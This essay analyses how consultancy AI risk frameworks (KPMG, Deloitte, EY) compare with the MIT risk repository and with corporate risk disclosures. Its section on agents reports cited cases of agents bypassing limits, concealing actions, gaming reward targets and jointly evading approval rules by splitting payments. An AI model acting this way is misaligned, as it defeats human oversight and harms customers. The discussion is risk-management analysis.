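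### A broader list of AI risks

The AI Risk Repository, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is one of the broadest lists of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024) collected risks from existing frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, the way people interact with AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reports that the repository drew on 74 frameworks by July 2026 and notes that it does not explain how to measure any of the risks. A company can therefore use the repository to look for risks it has missed, but not to design tests for them.

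The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, sorts risks into three broader groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as labour market disruption. It classes loss of human control over AI as a malfunction.

The frameworks in the 2024 review covered an average of 8 of the MIT list's 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% included risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3% included the welfare of AI systems. Academics and governments have often omitted these topics, so an accounting firm that does the same is not unusual.

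### What KPMG, Deloitte and EY name

KPMG publishes the most detailed list. Its global framework, published in April (KPMG, 2026), has the same ten pillars as its guide to risks and controls but defines safety more broadly, to cover "societal well-being" as well as people, business and property. The framework also defines safety and security separately, which the British edition of the guide, published a month earlier, did not.

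Deloitte lists seven qualities that AI should have: fairness, reliability, safety and security, transparency about how it reaches its results, privacy, responsibility, and accountability. These are aims, so a manager still has to work out what could go wrong. Deloitte also publishes separate advice on AI agents in a guide for banks by Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, as does EY in *How to control the three unique categories of agentic AI risk* (2026).

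The table shows which risks, drawn mostly from the MIT list, these documents cover. "Named" means the document states the risk or its direct opposite, such as fairness for discrimination. "Implied" means a broader principle or a control could cover it, and "no" means no principle or category does. Deloitte's "responsible" is too broad to count, since it could cover almost any risk.

| Risk | KPMG framework and guide | Deloitte framework | Deloitte on agents in banks | EY on agents |
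|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| Loss of privacy | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| Attacks on the AI system | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| False or unreliable output | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| Decisions nobody can explain | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Misuse of AI to harm others | Named | Implied | Named | No |
| People trusting AI too much | Implied | No | Named | Named |
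| Environmental harm | Named | No | No | No |
| Job losses | No | No | No | No |
| AI pursuing the wrong goal or evading control | Implied | Implied | Named | Named |
| Several agents interacting badly | No | No | Named | Named |
| Failures spreading across companies | No | No | Named | Implied |

The two documents on agents deal mainly with the risks that agents add to the ordinary risks of AI, so a "no" in those columns may not indicate a gap in the firm's wider advice. Some ratings are also debatable. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) similarly matched the risks that OpenAI had prioritised against the 24 MIT subdomains.

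KPMG is the clearest about harm to people outside the company, with a category called "Threat to Humans". Deloitte's general advice focuses more on risks to the company. In its step on identifying risks, Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI in practice* recommends guarding against "external sources that could negatively affect the model and the business strategy". The article discusses ethics and equity elsewhere, but a manager who followed only that step could overlook the harm a model might do to customers.

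EY's example of an agent exploiting a badly chosen target is a fraud detection system that flags every transaction as suspicious to raise its "detection rate". The article doesn't mention that this would also harm everyone whose payment the bank then blocks.

Misuse is harder to fit into these frameworks because it may not involve the company's own AI. A fraudster could clone a customer's voice to get past a bank's security checks without touching the bank's AI systems, so an inventory of those systems would not include the risk. KPMG says its guide should complement a company's existing frameworks for security, privacy and suppliers. The bank's fraud team may therefore already cover voice cloning, but the bank would need to confirm that it does.

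### Agents and loss of control

The documents on agents come much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. EY warns that agents may drift from their original goals, exploit loopholes in how they are rewarded or pursue hidden objectives. Goss and colleagues describe "runaway agents" that take unintended actions and may conceal them or bypass limits, such as a payment-routing agent that gets around its limits and misallocates funds. This is a loss of control, although the damage they describe is a delayed payment or a failed reconciliation rather than a catastrophe for society.

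Goss and colleagues add four risks that arise only when agents work together. One is that a group of agents could learn to avoid approval rules without any agent being told to. Suppose a bank requires a manager to approve payments above £10,000. One agent might split a £12,000 invoice into two of £6,000 because small invoices clear faster, and a second agent might pay both. Each step would comply with the rule, but no manager would see the full amount.

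Deloitte's guide covers a wide range of agent risks, partly because Goss and colleagues searched the MIT database and found more than 350 risks that could arise from autonomous behaviour. The guide should therefore do well in a comparison with an MIT list, but it is still a good sign that a consultancy consulted an outside list instead of relying only on its own framework.

The firms disagree about human supervision. KPMG's guide treats a lack of meaningful human review as a risk in itself. Goss and colleagues say that putting a person at every step could be "counterproductive" for agents, because it would remove the gain in speed. They suggest that people supervise the process as a whole, with help from "guardian agents", AI systems that monitor other agents. EY wants trained staff with the power to pause or shut down an agent. A bank could therefore describe the same missing sign-off in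 its register as a weakness or as sensible design, depending on which firm advised it.

KPMG's guide, whose British edition dates from March 2026, has no category for agents. A month earlier, KPMG (2026) was already offering to help clients "proactively manage the risks of agentic AI". A company that used only the free guide would get an older view of AI than a paying client would. McKinsey (2025) also covered agents separately, in a playbook on deploying them that warned technology leaders of "novel and complex risks".

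### Which omissions are reasonable

A company that only uses AI does not need to address every risk on the MIT list. A bank that buys a chatbot, for example, can do little about the welfare of AI systems, the global concentration of power or the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Developers and governments are better placed to handle those, but the bank can still ask its supplier what tests the model has been through.

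Whether other omissions matter depends on what the AI can do. A chatbot that only answers questions about fees has little opportunity to escape control. If the bank lets it issue refunds through a second agent that makes payments, loss of control and interactions between agents belong in the risk register. A framework that omits these risks would be adequate only for the first system, and the bank might not notice when it had moved to the second.

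Job losses are harder to leave out. A bank that replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot causes the harm by its own decision and knows who is affected. It may prefer to leave the job losses to its personnel department, but then nobody weighs them alongside the chatbot's other effects.

Someone outside the companies has to assess the risk of AI failures that affect many of them at once. KPMG's guide recommends plans for moving an AI system to another supplier, which would help one bank if its supplier failed. But no bank's own register can show that 30 other banks depend on the same model and plan to switch to the same alternative. Only a regulator or another body with access to all the registers could see this, so the frameworks can reasonably leave that assessment to others. They could still prompt companies to report which suppliers they depend on.

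### What companies tell investors

Risk registers are mostly private, but listed companies have to describe their main risks in public. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify references to AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The table shows their results by type of risk, with approximate 2025 report counts calculated from the percentages. A report can appear in several rows.

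| Type of AI risk | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 | Reports in 2025 (of 1,561) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and competition | 5.9% | 27.4% | 428 |
| Cybersecurity | 4.1% | 25.7% | 401 |
| Operational or technical failure | 5.9% | 24.2% | 378 |
| Regulation and compliance | 5.1% | 20.5% | 320 |
| Reputation and ethics | 3.4% | 15.9% | 248 |
| Suppliers | 2.0% | 12.2% | 190 |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 1.0% | 10.4% | 162 |
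| Effects on the workforce | 1.4% | 8.5% | 132 |
| Environment | 0.2% | 2.9% | 45 |
| National security | 0.5% | 2.7% | 42 |

Among the 339 reports collected by April 2026, the share mentioning AI risk had risen to 66.4%, and cybersecurity had become the most commonly mentioned risk, at 53.4%. Those reports may not be typical of the full year.

Small differences between the rows mean little. When Jaworski and Sutton compared the risk types chosen by the model with those chosen by a human, the average overlap was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They think much of the gap arose because the model applied more labels than the person, many of them valid. The model was more reliable at deciding whether a passage mentioned AI risk at all.

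Few companies gave details. Jaworski and Sutton called a disclosure substantive if it described how the harm could happen and gave specific controls, systems or targets. Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, only 67 met that standard, or 4.3% of all reports. Most of the others only named an area of concern. After checking by hand, Jaworski and Sutton found incidents caused by AI in only four reports from the whole period. Annual reports therefore cannot show whether companies with longer lists of risks suffer fewer failures.

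American companies have changed even faster. The Conference Board, a business membership organisation and think tank, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Smaller companies disclose less. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) found that 43% of all American annual filings for 2024 mentioned AI in their risk sections.

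Counts by risk type depend heavily on the method, as two studies of S&P 500 filings from 2025 show. Greaves (2025), in *S&P 500’s Automation Anxieties*, counted companies that had added or expanded warnings since their previous filing:

- 193 on malicious use of AI;
- 168 on competition;
- 95 on exposing confidential data or intellectual property;
- 57 on AI failing to deliver the expected benefits;
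- 56 on outside suppliers of AI.

The number that mentioned biased AI also rose, from 70 to 146. But The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that only 20% of the index, about 100 companies, reported AI-related cybersecurity risk, and that 18 mentioned exposure through suppliers. Reputational risk was the most common, at 38%. The companies were largely the same, so differences in how the researchers categorized risks must explain much of the gap. The result of comparing a framework with company disclosures therefore depends on which count is used.

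The most direct comparison with the frameworks comes from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who read the filings of 50 companies and sorted the wider risks to society by MIT subdomain. The most common subdomain, which covers cyberattacks and weapons, appeared in 27 companies' filings. Nineteen companies mentioned AI that was not capable or robust enough, and 14 mentioned leaks of private information. None mentioned environmental harm, job displacement, dangerous capabilities or risks from interacting agents.

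Those gaps partly match gaps in the frameworks. No framework in the comparison covers job losses, and KPMG's guide and Deloitte's framework omit interacting agents. But companies in Britain most often report the risk of falling behind competitors, which neither KPMG's guide nor Deloitte's seven qualities include. KPMG also gives sustainability a separate pillar, yet only 2.9% of British reports mentioned AI's environmental impact. These differences suggest that companies do not simply copy their advisers.

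Annual reports are only indirect evidence about risk registers. Companies write them to tell investors what could damage the company, so they tend to describe an injury to a customer as a risk to reputation. A bank may or may not list the injury itself in its private register.

### What the surveys add

Surveys can cover practices that companies do not publish, but the best-known ones often come from firms that sell AI governance. Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and technology leaders and found that only 21% of companies had a mature way of governing agents, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Shows AI Adoption Racing Ahead of Governance Readiness* (2026). In an article for Deloitte, Bayiates cites the same survey, recommends governance teams drawn from several departments, and warns of "potentially costly" risks for companies that rush.

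A firm that writes a survey also chooses the possible answers, which can decide the result. If a survey asks managers to pick their biggest AI risks from ten options and job losses are not among them, the published ranking will seem to show that managers are unconcerned about job losses. This can happen without bad faith, because a consultancy's staff will naturally list the problems they know, which are the ones clients pay them to solve.

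In their study of annual reports, Jaworski and Sutton checked whether their ten existing types missed anything. They had the language model create its own labels for about 100 passages, and all 107 labels it produced fitted within the ten types. Consultancies could run a similar check by asking respondents an open question before showing them the options.

The Conference Board, which sells memberships and data on corporate practice but is not a consultancy, surveyed 130 executives. Asked for the AI risks most significant to their company, 58% cited cybersecurity, 33% privacy, 28% operational problems and 27% legal liability. Only 9% said their company was very prepared to comply with AI regulation. The sample is small and mostly from American public companies.

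In the same survey, 75% of the executives expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years. Yet Greaves found that S&P 500 filings rarely mentioned risks to jobs. Many executives evidently expect this disruption but do not regard it as a risk to their own company. A framework that covered only risks to the company would not change their minds.

### Other reasons for similar lists

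Companies could end up with similar registers without any influence from consultancies, for example because they face the same regulation. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on London's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, a market for smaller companies with lighter governance rules. The difference in rules probably contributed to this gap, though AIM companies also have fewer staff to think about AI.

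A comparison of Europe and the United States suggests that law is only part of the explanation. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found that large European companies focused on the same three concerns as American ones: cybersecurity, reputation and regulation. It attributed the rise in disclosure in Europe to new EU rules, and in the United States more to market pressure. However, the two regions are not fully separate, because European law also applies to many American companies. According to Greaves, the number of S&P 500 companies citing the EU's AI Act rose from 21 to 67 in a year.

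Shared sources are another explanation. KPMG built its guide around ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A bank that had never hired KPMG but had read NIST's free framework could choose many of the same headings. KPMG would then be passing on a public standard, which is a weaker influence than inventing one.

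Lawyers have an especially strong influence on public filings. Lee, Ryan and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Walker, write in *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) that drafting the risk sections is "inherently defensive" and that companies often look at what their peers have written. Goodwin's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* (2025) quotes another lawyer, Kaitlin Betancourt, as saying that companies "risk being the outlier" if they don't mention AI. Cooley's *The Most Common AI “Risk Factor” Categories* supplies sample wording. A company has little to lose by adding a general warning and could face a lawsuit for omitting one, which would explain why so few disclosures are specific.

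There is less evidence on insurers. *Agentic AI* (Haslam, 2026) advises clients of the insurance broker WTW on the danger of staff adopting agents without approval. *Mapping AI Risks* (Bundschuh and Fassbach, 2026), by an insurance broker and a lawyer specialising in directors' liability, examines the AI disclosures of 26 companies. Insurance brokers are therefore reading these disclosures and offering advice, but this does not show that they have changed any company's risk register.

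Companies also learn from the same events and buy from the same suppliers. In Britain, the share of annual reports mentioning AI risk tripled in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after the release of ChatGPT. The number of S&P 500 companies citing deepfakes rose from 16 to 40 in a year. Two banks that use the same Microsoft product will probably find the same faults. In 2025, 98 British reports named Microsoft as an AI supplier, more than named any other company, followed by Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

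These explanations overlap with consultancy influence. For example, Deloitte and the University of Southern California analyse S&P 500 companies' risk disclosures each year, according to *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A lawyer who consulted that analysis to see what a client's peers had disclosed would be using Deloitte's categories without hiring Deloitte.

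### Raising the baseline or narrowing attention

The best argument for the frameworks is that many companies would have almost nothing without them. In 2025, 58.8% of British annual reports did not mention AI risk. Only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed expertise in AI, and 23% of the executives surveyed by the Conference Board considered their board highly fluent in AI. A company starting with so little gains a great deal from KPMG's 18 categories, even if a specialist would want more.

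Checklists also work in other kinds of safety engineering. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* argues that going through a list makes engineers significantly less likely to overlook a risk. The firms' lists are not unusually narrow, either. KPMG's guide covers at least nine of the 24 MIT subdomains, including offensive content and the pollution of information sources, while the average framework in the 2024 review covered eight.

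The opposing argument is that managers have limited time and move on once a register has an entry under every heading, because it looks complete. KPMG warns that its guide is incomplete, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* says the same of its own much longer catalogue, but people think more freely when they start from a blank page. Before using a framework, the bank's payments staff might have asked what would happen if two agents approved each other's work. With the guide in front of them, they could spend the hour deciding which of 18 categories fits each known problem. The scoring methods and software that many companies use can then remove unusual risks that did make the list.

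If many companies use the same framework, they are also likely to miss the same risks. Suppose each of ten banks, working independently, has a 30% chance of overlooking a risk. The chance that all ten overlook it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, so at least one bank will almost certainly notice it and can warn the others. If all ten instead rely entirely on one framework that has a 10% chance of omitting the risk, each bank is less likely to miss it, but the chance that all ten miss it rises to 10%. Real banks fall between these extremes, because they already share regulators and suppliers but also assess some risks themselves.

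The British figures give little support to a simple account of narrowing, since every type of AI risk became more common between 2023 and 2025. But they cover the whole market, so they could rise even if the clients of any one adviser grew more alike. Most plausibly, frameworks help companies that start with no list of risks and can hold back those with the expertise to write a better one. Companies with that expertise could use both their own knowledge and the framework by having staff write their own list before reading the consultant's.

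### Separating influence from coincidence

A convincing test would track companies' risk registers before and after they hired an adviser, and compare the changes with those at similar companies that didn't hire one. Suppose 20 banks hire KPMG and 20 similar banks don't. Both groups start with an average of 6 of KPMG's 18 categories in their registers. Two years later, the clients average 13 and the others average 10. The clients added seven categories, but the other banks added four without KPMG's help, so the clients would probably have added about four anyway. KPMG's estimated influence is the remaining three.

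That estimate could still mislead, because a bank may hire KPMG just when it decides to take AI risk seriously. British independence rules partly solve this problem. When KPMG becomes a listed bank's auditor, it can no longer sell the bank most kinds of advice, so the bank has to find another adviser for reasons that have little to do with AI. If the bank's register then became more like the new adviser's framework, the adviser's influence would be a better explanation than a change of attitude at the bank.

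Researchers could also look for details that only one firm uses. Headings such as "privacy" and "fairness" are too common to identify a source, but "Unsafe Prompt Engineering" is more distinctive. The best marker may be the definition of safety in the British edition of KPMG's guide, which appears to contain a copying error. If a register repeated that definition word for word, the wording would almost certainly have come from KPMG.

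None of the large disclosure studies compares companies by adviser. Jaworski and Sutton sort companies by sector and stock market, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues by industry, and the Conference Board by sector and region. Jaworski and Sutton have published all 24,189 passages they classified, so another researcher could add each company's auditor from its annual report. Annual reports usually don't name the firm that helped write the risk register, so a regulator would probably have to ask companies for that information.
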